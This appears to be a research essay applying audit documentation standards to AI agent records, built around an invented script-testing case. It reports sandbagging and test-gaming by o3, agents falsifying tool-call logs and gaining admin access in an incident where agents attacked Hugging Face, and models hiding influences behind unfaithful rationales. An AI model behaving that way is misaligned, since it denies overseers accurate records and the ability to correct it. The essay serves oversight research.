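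Discarded attempts are harder to classify. An auditor may change her mind about a doubtful debt just by thinking about it, but an agent that abandons an approach has often already run something and obtained a result, and a failed test is still a result. The first runs of the three Gridlib scripts were therefore procedures, and the Board's allowance for interim conclusions does not cover them.

Some discarded attempts matter even though they had no effect on the outcome. In one example that Kirgis and colleagues collect, OpenAI's o3 model tried and failed to find a solution that had leaked into a task's metadata. In another, it considered underperforming on purpose before answering honestly. An audit file could probably leave out the equivalent of either, because neither weakens the support for the final answer. But a manager deciding whether to give the agent a more sensitive task would want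 to know about both. The documentation rule mainly serves people judging a finished audit, while the reader of an agent's report is often judging the agent too.

The Board's line therefore needs an addition for agents. The report should cover every check the agent ran that bears on a conclusion, including those whose results it discarded, and the company should keep the transcript for everything else. An agent that tried 300 settings and kept the best one can report this in a sentence and attach the list. The recorder has to preserve the information needed for this. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends keeping each retry distinguishable from the attempt before it, because a later success can otherwise hide an earlier failure.

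### Who writes the transcript

The harness, the software that calls tools on a model's behalf, usually writes the transcript too. The model does not normally control the harness, so the transcript is a useful check on the agent's report, but the reader then has to rely on the harness to record events accurately.

Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, left tool calls out of its records in ordinary use. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three in one reply, it refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. For this reason or a similar one, tool calls were missing from its records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model. Nothing in these records was false, but a reader could not tell from them that calls were missing. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have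 misled a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

Many systems try to make logs trustworthy with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it. Anyone who later changes an entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to another harness and made it write false records as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

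Careful readers don't reliably catch such faults either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three models and a panel of people whether each record was genuine.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Genuine records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

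Gemini found the most alterations but also rejected two in five genuine records. The researchers had refined their alterations until a strong model could not tell which copy in a pair was altered, so clumsier changes would be easier to find. All three models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

Auditors have long dealt with a similar problem by seeking evidence from outside the company. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone, which is why an auditor asks the bank to confirm a balance. For an agent, the equivalent is a record written by a system that the agent does not control. To guard against faults in the harness as well, the harness must not control that system either.

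Dai and colleagues built a system in which a separate process keeps a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every program that starts and every file that changes. Simple rules then compare this ledger with the harness's own record. Items found only in the ledger were omitted from the record, and items found only in the record were invented or changed. In the cleanest test, with the rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed items raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records before the researchers exempted more kinds of harmless text.

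It was important that the ledger recorded programs as well as messages. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the logged messages also showed a pass. The ledger still showed the failure in every case, because it included the failure code that each test program returned when it ended.

The method has limits. The ledger holds only that code for the last tool output of a run, because the harness never sends the output back to the model. The researchers tested it only on tasks that lasted seven minutes at most. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked. It is also weak evidence if the company that runs the agent can rewrite it. For one set of runs, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched. None of the 16 agent frameworks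 they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

The company in the Gridlib example could keep a simple version of such a ledger by having its machines log when each script starts and ends. If the agent's report is accurate, the log for 5 October will contain 183 starts for the 180 scripts that ran, because three of them ran twice. Any starts logged for the other 60 daily scripts will have ended with the "access denied" error. Someone could check this in minutes. The log would show that a payroll script ran, but not whether it printed the right total.

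### What it takes to support a claim about every action

A manager often wants to rely on a claim about everything an agent did. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm uses an agent to summarize documents and email them, and claims that a person approves every external email. The parties have to agree on the terms of such a claim before anyone opens a log.

Under the policy in this case, P-7 version 3, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent emails an attachment to an outside address. A grant is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. It must name the recipient and identify the attachment by its hash, a code that changes if the file changes. The case covers all emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March 2026. Three different systems keep records: the agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail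 gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

The fourth element of an auditable claim, after the policy, the actions and the records, is the decision rule. The records contradict the claim if they show at least one violation. They support it if they show that every covered email was recorded and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable.

Zhao then follows the claim through five states of the evidence:

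- **A.** The auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. The claim is undecidable, because a configuration does not show what the agent sent.
- **B.** For one email, all three logs agree. A user approved the grant at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment. This email complied, but the auditor must still match all the others.
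- **C.** For another email, the agent's log contains a confirmation that the user gave in the chat window. The authorization server's log is complete and holds no grant. This contradicts the claim about March, even though the user may well have meant to send the email.
- **D.** A third email has no grant in the agent's log, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The email is undecidable. Reporting a violation would be an error, because a grant may have existed, but the lost log is a finding in its own right.
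- **E.** The agent's log carries a valid signature and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have left one out, or a person may have used the account. The fourth email is undecidable.

Many approval features would fall under State C, because a button in the agent's own interface produces a record that the agent's side writes. State D usefully corrects a presumption that the PCAOB considered and dropped, that if papers were missing, the work had not been done.

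Zhao argues from the case that agents add three conditions to ordinary audit practice. The first is coverage, which means that supporting the claim requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as a log of every action, kept independently of the agent's side. The second is authorization, which requires independent evidence that a person approved this recipient and this attachment. The third is to treat integrity and completeness separately, because a signature protects the entries in a log but can't reveal that one is missing.

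The proofs of these conditions compare two possible histories of March that leave the same log. In one, the agent sent two approved emails. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. Any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". By the same reasoning, no rule can support a claim if a violation could have happened without changing the independent records the rule reads.

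Zhao makes the strong assumption that the agent's side may omit actions but never records one that did not happen. Zhao also assumes, just as strongly, that independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them, that nobody on the agent's side can alter their logs, and that an approval under a user's account came from that user. The assumption about invented entries matters most in State C, where the evidence that the agent sent the email comes partly from the agent's own entry. Dropping that assumption would not give coverage to a claim that lacks it, because more histories would then fit the same records.

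The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even a perfect gateway log does not help if the agent can send email another way. Zhao invented the case for teaching, so no agent ran, and nobody has yet tested whether auditors who use the method reach better verdicts. Such a test is needed to establish the method's practical value, though not to support the argument about the two histories.

Independent records are also easier to find for some kinds of work than others. An email must pass through a gateway and a payment through a bank. But when an agent reads 50 contracts and judges that none is unusual, an outside system may be able to log only that the agent opened the files.

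### Repeating the work

A reviewer who doubts a record can also try to reperform the work. With agents, it matters a great deal whether the reviewer repeats the whole task or a single step.

Rerunning an agent on the same task is a weak check on its first run. The provider may have changed the model since, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats a later call to a hosted model as a new experiment. Runs also differ when nothing has changed. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models perform 19 tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 between runs and the inputs to those tools scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be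 more consistent.

Many of these differences are harmless. In Yagubyan's tests, variation in the details did not predict whether the agent succeeded, but variation in the choice and order of tools did. The half of the results that were more consistent in this respect were correct 90% of the time, and the rest 61%.

Even an identical answer does not show that the agent did the same work. Khatchadourian examined 2,957 runs on invented financial tasks. On a task involving faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials for 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in all three for only 26%. In one case, a trade record contained a negative price. All three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only the first called the tool that refers a problem to a person. A reviewer who reran this case and compared only the decisions would have confirmed the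 first result without noticing the difference.

The number of runs also affects whether they all agree. In Khatchadourian's illustration, a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will do so only 43% of the time. A report that an agent "gave the same answer every time" should therefore include the number of runs.

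Repeating a single step is usually a better check. The reviewer of the Gridlib work can run script 0117 with version 5.0 without the agent. Ordinary software gives the same output if its inputs and environment are the same, and Zhao demonstrates this with a program that scores agent configurations. With every component fixed at a stated version, a rerun reproduced the full output byte for byte.

Rerunning the scripts is a useful check only if someone saved the inputs. The scripts in the example read a copy of the company's data, and if the company deletes that copy, a rerun in November will use November's data. A different result might then come from the changed data rather than an error in the report. With a hash of the old data, a reviewer could tell that something had changed but not what. Khatchadourian lists what a reviewer needs to hold fixed, including the instructions, the tools and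 the state of the environment, and recommends saving what each tool received and returned.

In Khatchadourian's experiments, when decisions changed between trials, the program that ran the trials rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool outputs empty, so the logs could not be used to check whether the agents' statements had support. If the program could not find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default, and the simplified logs do not distinguish these defaults from real decisions.

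With saved inputs and outputs, a reviewer can also replay a run. Chawla and Koul's recorder can supply the model's saved replies instead of calling the model, and 20 such replays gave identical results. The recorder can also supply part of a run from the record and execute the rest. For the Gridlib task, the reviewer could take the agent's decisions from the record and run the scripts again, which would test the results without depending on the model's behavior.

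A replay that takes everything from the record proves much less, because it will reproduce any false test result the harness saved. The word "replay" can also be misleading, since three of NovaFabric's five replay modes only read the saved record. One of these three, called "exact", only reports whether the run meets the conditions for an exact repetition.

### Asking the agent afterwards

When a record is unclear, it is easiest to ask the agent. Its answer is like an auditor's oral explanation, which can clarify a working paper but is not enough on its own. According to the PCAOB, one benefit of good documentation is that reviewers would depend less on slow and sometimes inaccurate accounts of what auditors had done.

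Xu and colleagues found that agents can be quite good at answering questions about their work. But a separate model with the complete record did about as well, so the agents' answers were useful mostly because they saved someone from searching the record.

An agent's later answer is least useful where the record has a gap. If the manager asks whether the agent searched the 60 scripts that lacked credentials, and the transcript contains no such search, a yes from the agent gives her no new evidence. The agent may also give whatever answer she seems to want. A sensible rule is to ask the agent where in the record the evidence is, and then to look there. If the answer influences a conclusion, the file should include the question and answer, their date, and the model version, much as an auditor documents an important inquiry to management.

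### Reconstructing events from a very large record

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders tried to establish what the agents had done. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

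No one had organized this material by event, so the investigators reconstructed what happened largely by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They would not have needed to estimate if a time had been saved with each action.

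The investigators also tested how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps. Like comparing an agent's log with a mail gateway, this test let them estimate how much was missing.

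The comparison was weaker than Zhao's model requires, because the agents could affect both records. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an automated search had missed some of them. METR also noted that fully successful tampering might leave no trace. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

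The investigators also did not know why many agents stopped early on 12 July. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

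## Can an agent's reasons for its judgements be documented?

The logs of the Gridlib task can show that the agent ran 180 scripts and searched the text of 1,000 others, but not why it divided the work that way or why it decided that one more run was enough to settle three failures. ISA 230 requires auditors to document the significant professional judgements behind their conclusions, and both of these choices would count as such judgements. An agent can easily write a reason for each choice, but that reason may have little to do with how it made the choice.

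*Recon* (2026), a paper on predicting what people will do, distinguishes the thinking that leads to an action from an explanation constructed afterwards to fit it. If a person orders orange juice, "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, though the first would fit water equally well. The Gridlib agent could write that it ran the daily scripts because a failure there would do harm soonest. Readers couldn't tell from that sentence that it might have run them because the schedule was the first list it opened.

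Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Many papers assume that stated reasoning is faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to make a model interpretable.

### Experiments with planted hints

Nobody can read a model's real reasons directly, so researchers often supply one in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation acknowledges it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added a line such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test. If a model changed its answer to D, the line was probably the cause, because chance and small wording changes made models switch only 1% to 5% of the time. A second model then judged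 whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged the hint in 59% of these cases, while a DeepSeek model without that training did so in 7%. The rates were lower for other hints. When a user asked "Are you sure?", models that changed their answer almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests with the same kinds of hint had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, so some newer models acknowledge hints more often. Hints that someone favoured a particular answer were acknowledged in 53.9% of cases, a lower rate than for most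 other kinds. An agent is likely to meet this kind of hint at work, where the person who delegates a task often hopes for a certain result.

Young also searched the texts for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. This method is crude, since a text can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. The gap is still a bad sign for agent reports, which are closer to answers than to chains of thought. An influence may appear in a model's reasoning but not in the report the manager reads.

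*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to agent work. The researchers asked 15 models for advice on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included signs of what the user would prefer. These were either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers placed the same text in either the user's message or the output of a tool. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

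All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the text came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. An agent learns most of what it knows about a task through tools, often from raw files. If the Gridlib agent came across an email saying the manager hoped to upgrade that week, it might well leave the email out of its reasons for stopping early. The experiment was simpler than real work, since the researchers wrote the tool call and the models only continued from its output.

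Better instructions did not reliably fix the problem. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source, the difference between tools and messages narrowed for seven of the 15. For the Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because they became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most seven points.

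OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a second model has more trouble inferring from the text what Astra did. In tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter, sometimes empty reasoning. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra reasoned for longer, but it remained in two sets of tests, one on health questions that included a patient's opinion and one on destructive actions. In both sets, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale" for them.

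Astra's final answers, however, cited the planted influence more often than Sol's in two sets of tests, including the one with patients' opinions. A reader who sees only the report may therefore be slightly better off with Astra in such cases, even though its reasoning is less informative. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

An agent's reasons may become harder to document. According to Fortune (2026), several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its computation without writing it down. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

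### What the hint experiments leave open

Hint experiments may make models look less faithful than they are. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these experiments treat incomplete explanations as false ones. A model computes many things in parallel, so any short account in words must leave something out. They had three small models explain the same answers repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With two less obvious hints, generating more explanations made little difference.

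This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it is less useful to someone who reads working papers. A file contains one explanation rather than the best of 16, and that explanation is defective if it omits a factor that mattered.

The measures of faithfulness are also in dispute. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared one automatic measure with human labels. The measure scored 0.349, where guessing would score 0.5, so it tended to rate unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. The percentages from any one method are therefore rough.

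Written reasoning can also change what a model does. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave a model 400 choices between two actions in a simulated household and inserted a plausible but wrong rationale before each choice. The model followed the rationale to the wrong action 81.75% of the time. After the model was trained to compare actions, this fell to 28.25%. When prevented from writing any rationale, the trained model still chose correctly 80.75% of the time, down from 86.50%.

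The best evidence in favour of chain of thought comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR gave models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answer. Some clues were so complicated that a model could not use them without working through them in writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. A separate detector that read the reasoning correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. The models date from 2025, and METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably.

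METR's result suggests that a chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task. A calculation over many invoices probably requires one. But a model can decide to stop testing, or to open one folder before another, without long reasoning, and explain the decision afterwards. Many of the judgements that an auditor would have to document are of this simpler kind, so METR's result gives less reason to trust a model's explanations of them.

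### Justification and cause

One reply is that working papers have always recorded justifications, not mental causes. A justification is an argument that the evidence supports the conclusion, and a reader can check it without knowing what went on in the auditor's head, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to a model's reasoning, called coverage, which measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output.

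The reply works well when a conclusion follows from listed results. In the rewritten Gridlib report, the agent concludes that it cannot confirm that all 1,240 scripts are compatible, because it ran only 180 and has no result for 60. An engineer can check this against the attached files. The files support the conclusion equally well whether the agent wrote it because of the evidence or because its training made it generally cautious.

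Documentation works less well for choices about which evidence to collect. The FRC's guidance on agentic AI describes systems in which a language model designs the work programme, and it warns that faulty reasoning can produce a programme that doesn't suit the goal. The rest of the system's work depends on that programme. A reader can check that the results support the conclusion but still not know what results a different programme might have produced.

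Suppose that 20 scripts are broken and all of them are among the 1,000 that run less often. A random sample of 180 from the whole collection would very probably have included at least one, but the agent chose only daily scripts, so it could not have found any. Its stated reason, that daily failures do harm soonest, is a good one and may be true. But if the agent was drawn to the scripts most likely to pass, it could give the same reason, and the results would be biased towards the answer the manager wanted without any false statement in the file.

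Decisions about when to stop are even harder to see. The agent reran the three scripts that failed but none of the 177 that passed. Rerunning only the failures can only increase the number of passes. If six scripts each fail half the time, one would expect about three to fail on the first run and the other three to be among the 177 that passed. An even-handed agent would have rerun some of the passes too. Its reason for the reruns, "to see whether the failures were temporary", is sensible but doesn't reveal the imbalance.

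Omissions are the hardest case, because a justification covers only what is in the file. If an agent reads 50 contracts and decides that one odd clause is not worth mentioning, the reader has no argument about that clause to check. A complete list of what the agent examined helps, since the reader can pick a contract and read it. But even a complete transcript will not show an option that the agent never considered.

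A fixed rule for selecting scripts makes the hidden cause of the agent's choices less important. If the manager tells the agent to draw the scripts at random with a program and a stated starting number, the agent's preferences cannot affect which scripts it runs, and another engineer can draw the same ones. If the agent picks the rule, somebody still has to judge that choice, but they have one visible decision to assess instead of 240 whose causes are hidden.

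### Whether human rationales are more faithful

People also find reasons for conclusions they already want. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents under growing pressure to finish a task shift from applying rules to writing explanations that justify what they have done, sometimes even when the action still complies with the rules. The paper likens this to motivated reasoning in people, which the psychologist Ziva Kunda described in 1990. An auditor with a Friday deadline may write that a sample of 25 was enough because the risk was low, and may believe it.

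This makes it unreasonable to demand a perfect record of causes from agents when nobody demands one from auditors. But general findings about motivated reasoning give no rate for audit files, so they don't establish that agents' and auditors' records are equally unfaithful. A fair comparison would give matched groups of auditors the same evidence, tell one group which conclusion the partner prefers, and check whether the working papers of those who were swayed mention the partner. The percentages for models would be much more informative with that figure for comparison.

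An auditor who writes a misleading rationale risks their career, while a model faces no comparable risk. Copies of a model may also share a blind spot, so a company that uses one agent for everything could have the same unstated bias in every file. But a company can check whether a piece of information affected an agent's decision by repeating the decision without it, which an auditor who has already seen the information cannot do.

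### The FRC's definition of explainability

In its 2025 guidance, the FRC defines explainability as how well people can understand what an AI tool does or decides. It treats transparency about the model's internal processing as a separate matter, and doesn't expect an explanation to provide it. For tools built on neural networks, the FRC accepts approximate or after-the-fact explanations of how inputs influence outputs. How much explanation is appropriate depends on what the tool is for.

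The FRC's example of a tool that marks unusual accounting entries shows why an explanation can be enough even if it doesn't describe the tool's computation. If the audit firm builds the tool on a neural network, the processing is too complex for people to follow, so the firm adds techniques that estimate which features of an entry most influenced the result. An auditor might learn that an entry stood out because its value was unusual for that description and time of day. The auditor can then design a test that looks at the value, and the firm bases its conclusion on that further work.

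An agent's own account of its reasons is a different kind of explanation from the one the FRC's firm uses. The firm uses a separate technique to estimate how inputs affect the output, while the agent's account is more output from the same model, with no measurement behind it. There may also be no person testing the item afterwards.

For an agent, the equivalent of the firm's technique would be to repeat the decision under controlled conditions. In the Gridlib case, an engineer could restore the saved inputs and have the agent plan the work 20 times with the manager's hopeful email and 20 times without it. If the agent chose the daily scripts 18 times in each set, the email probably made little difference. If it chose them 18 times with the email and six times without, the email affected the choice, regardless of the reasons the agent gave. This applies the method of the hint experiments to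 a single decision. It would be excessive for most tasks, but it could be used when a lot depends on one choice.

### What a record of judgement can contain

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) offers a useful structure for explaining the actions of an older kind of agent, a program that stores its beliefs and goals explicitly. The method draws on what the program has stored to list the goal the agent was pursuing, the conditions it believed to hold and its preferences between the available options. An agent that fetched coffee from the kitchen could explain in this way why it didn't go to the shop. A language model has no such list to consult, so what it writes under the same headings gives a reader something to check but isn't guaranteed to be true.

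For the choice of scripts in the Gridlib example, with more invented details, an entry might read:

> To find out whether any script will stop working or give different results with version 5.0, the agent will run the 240 scripts in the daily schedule and search the text of the other 1,000. It wrote this entry on 5 October at 13:52, before the first test. It also considered running all 1,240 scripts or a random 240. Running everything would give the best evidence but take about 12 hours, and the instructions ask for an answer today. A random 240 would give better evidence about the whole collection. The daily scripts would do harm soonest if they failed, but staff probably maintain them better than the rest, so they may pass more often. The instructions do not set a rule for choosing, so the agent chose to test first where a failure would do the most harm. With another day, it would run everything.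 If the upgrade breaks any daily script, it will also run 100 of the others at random. The agent also had an email of 2 October in which Dana Okafor hopes to upgrade this week.

None of this proves what caused the decision. The agent could have chosen the daily scripts immediately and added the other options to look thorough. If the software rather than the agent records the time of the entry, that time does rule out reasons fitted to the results. The agent also admitted that daily scripts may pass more often, which gives the manager a reason to ask for a random sample even if she knows nothing about the agent's motives.

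The line on what would change the choice is the most valuable, because someone can test it. If the upgrade breaks a daily script and the agent doesn't run 100 others, its behaviour doesn't match the record. An engineer could also give the agent another day and see whether it runs everything. Agents vary from run to run, so it would take several repetitions to show whether the stated condition matters.

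Software should fill in the last line from the transcript, because the work of Gema and colleagues suggests that a model may leave out this kind of information. The reader still won't know whether the email had any influence, but will know to consider it. The FRC's 2026 guidance recommends a similar safeguard for another reason. It suggests requiring an agentic system to record its goal, current state and key intermediate outputs, since a model's understanding of the goal can drift as it compresses earlier text. If the goal is written down at each major decision, a reader can see whether the agent was still answering the manager's question at that point.

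An entry of this length is reasonable only for significant judgements, as in ISA 230. For an agent, these are mainly choices that determine what evidence will exist, such as which items to select and when to stop, and decisions to dismiss a result that contradicts its conclusion. The Gridlib task would need perhaps three entries: one for the choice of scripts, one for relying on a text search for the other 1,000, and one for not investigating the three failures further.

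## Who should review the record, and does a clear record help them find errors?

In the invented Gridlib example, the software engineer Tomas Lind reviewed the agent's report on whether a library upgrade will break any of 1,240 scripts. The value of his review depends on what he knows about software and agents, what he had already heard about the task, and whether a clear record helps a reviewer notice mistakes. Experiments on auditors suggest that a clear record often doesn't help.

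### What "experienced" and "no previous connection" mean for agents

The reader in the audit rule knows auditing and the client's industry. For an agent's work, the equivalent of industry knowledge is competence in the task's field. One check in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* shows why this matters. It tests whether someone using only a keyboard can get stuck in one part of a web page. An agent may log that the keyboard focus, which determines what the next keystroke will affect, stayed on a radio button, and conclude that users are trapped there. But a radio button can properly keep the focus after someone selects it. The page fails only if the keys that should move the focus away don't work. A specialist would look in the log for the keys the agent tried, while many other readers would accept the finding because it came with a log.

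For a reader of agent reports, knowing how agents fail is the equivalent of knowing auditing. In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, agents most often failed by doing a real check and then claiming too much for it, so a reader should expect that failure. Their detector, which worked from a list of typical failures, caught many more unfaithful claims than the same model did without one. The detector also checked one claim at a time, which may explain part of the gain, but people would probably benefit from such a list too.

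Only a reader with no previous connection to the work can discover that the record is missing something, because that reader has not seen the conversation that led to the report. Suppose Dana Okafor, the manager who delegated the Gridlib task, had told the agent that a script passes if it finishes without an error. If the report left out this definition, she would still understand "177 scripts passed" because she would remember it, but Lind would have to guess what "passed" meant.

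The reader should also have no stake in the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, would bar auditors from examining work they supervised or had a meaningful part in. This rules out Okafor, who set the task and hopes to upgrade. Lind can be the reader even though he works for the same company, because the international audit standard allows a reader from inside the firm.

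### When no person can do the review

A company may have people who understand the work but cannot keep up with it, or it may have nobody who understands it. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot follow. A company can partly deal with volume by reviewing a random sample. Lack of competence is harder to fix. If nobody at the company can judge whether the agent's text search was adequate, the review entry should state that nobody reviewed the search, and the manager should treat the search result as unchecked.

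Competent reviewers may also become scarcer. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI did not make the developers significantly faster on average, and it impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. A reviewer of an agent's code needs these skills.

Some people already use models to read what other models produce. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that there was really no choice but to have another copy of Astra read the first one's output, and that people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier.

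The evidence on how well models review records is mixed. Yang and colleagues' detector did well, but the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used accepted nearly twice as many claims as a human reader did. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that METR used often adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. People were not clearly better. When Dai and colleagues altered records of coding runs, a panel of three people noticed fewer of the changes than any of the three models did.

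Models can also miss the same errors, in which case a second reviewer adds little. The accessibility study shows how this can happen, although its models were checking web pages rather than agents' work. Seven models from several developers each received a screenshot and a structural description of every page. Experts had reported keyboard traps in two cases, and all seven models missed both. Agents that could operate the pages found both. Two cases are very few, and the agents also had different instructions, but a plausible explanation is that a trap may become apparent only when someone presses the keys. Similarly, if an agent's file omits three failed runs, any model that reads only that file will miss them, regardless of who developed the model.

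It may help to let a reviewer decline to answer. In the accessibility study by Mishra and colleagues, a model asked about one requirement at a time declined to give a verdict on any of the seven pages in the keyboard-trap check. A person who reads "cannot tell" knows that someone still has to look, whereas a wrong "no fault found" ends the review. But the model declined 92 of the 250 cases in the whole study, which would leave a person with a lot of work.

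Asking the same model twice is a weak check. Mishra and colleagues ran one set of agents, built on GPT-5.5, through all 250 cases twice. The first run disagreed with the experts' reports in about 66 cases, and the second run changed only nine verdicts, so at least 57 of the disagreements remained. Some of these may be real faults that the experts did not list, rather than errors by the agents.

Requiring two different systems to agree also means missing more faults. The experts had reported faults in 78 of the cases. Both the page-operating agents and a model that could not operate pages flagged 45 of these, while at least one of them flagged 74. But accepting findings from either system also produced 63 that the experts had not reported, compared with 23 when both had to agree. For agent reports, missing a failure is usually worse than checking a log unnecessarily, so a company should probably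 send an objection from either reviewer to a person.

A model that has the record but not the conversation can therefore stand in for the experienced reviewer in a limited way, and it costs little to run. If it can't work out from the report how many scripts the agent ran, an engineer probably can't either, and the company can return the report before anyone spends time on it. But a model can take in several hundred pages of transcript that no engineer would read, so a record that a model understands may still be useless to a person. Bodkin and colleagues go further and argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding of AI systems without proof that such review is adequate.

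### How to run the test

The audit rule does not specify how to find out whether an outsider would understand a file. For agent reports, a researcher or a company could measure this directly:

1. Before the agent starts, someone writes a fixed set of questions about what the agent did, who did each part and on what evidence each conclusion rests. The agent does not see them.
2. Another person answers the questions from the transcript and any independent records, without seeing the agent's report. These answers are the key.
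3. A competent reader who has seen neither the conversation nor the transcript answers the same questions from the report and its attachments alone. "The record does not show this" is an acceptable answer.
4. Someone scores each answer as correct, wrong or not shown.

For the Gridlib task, the questions might include how many scripts the agent ran, how it chose them, what it did about the others, which sub-agent searched the text, and which results count against the conclusion. Asked how many scripts the agent ran, a reader with only its original sentence, "All 1,240 scripts are compatible", would probably answer 1,240, while a reader with the rewritten report should answer 180.

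The score should count wrong answers separately from missing ones, because wrong answers are worse. A reader who notices that a number is missing from the report can ask for it, but one who wrongly believes that the agent ran every script has no reason to ask.

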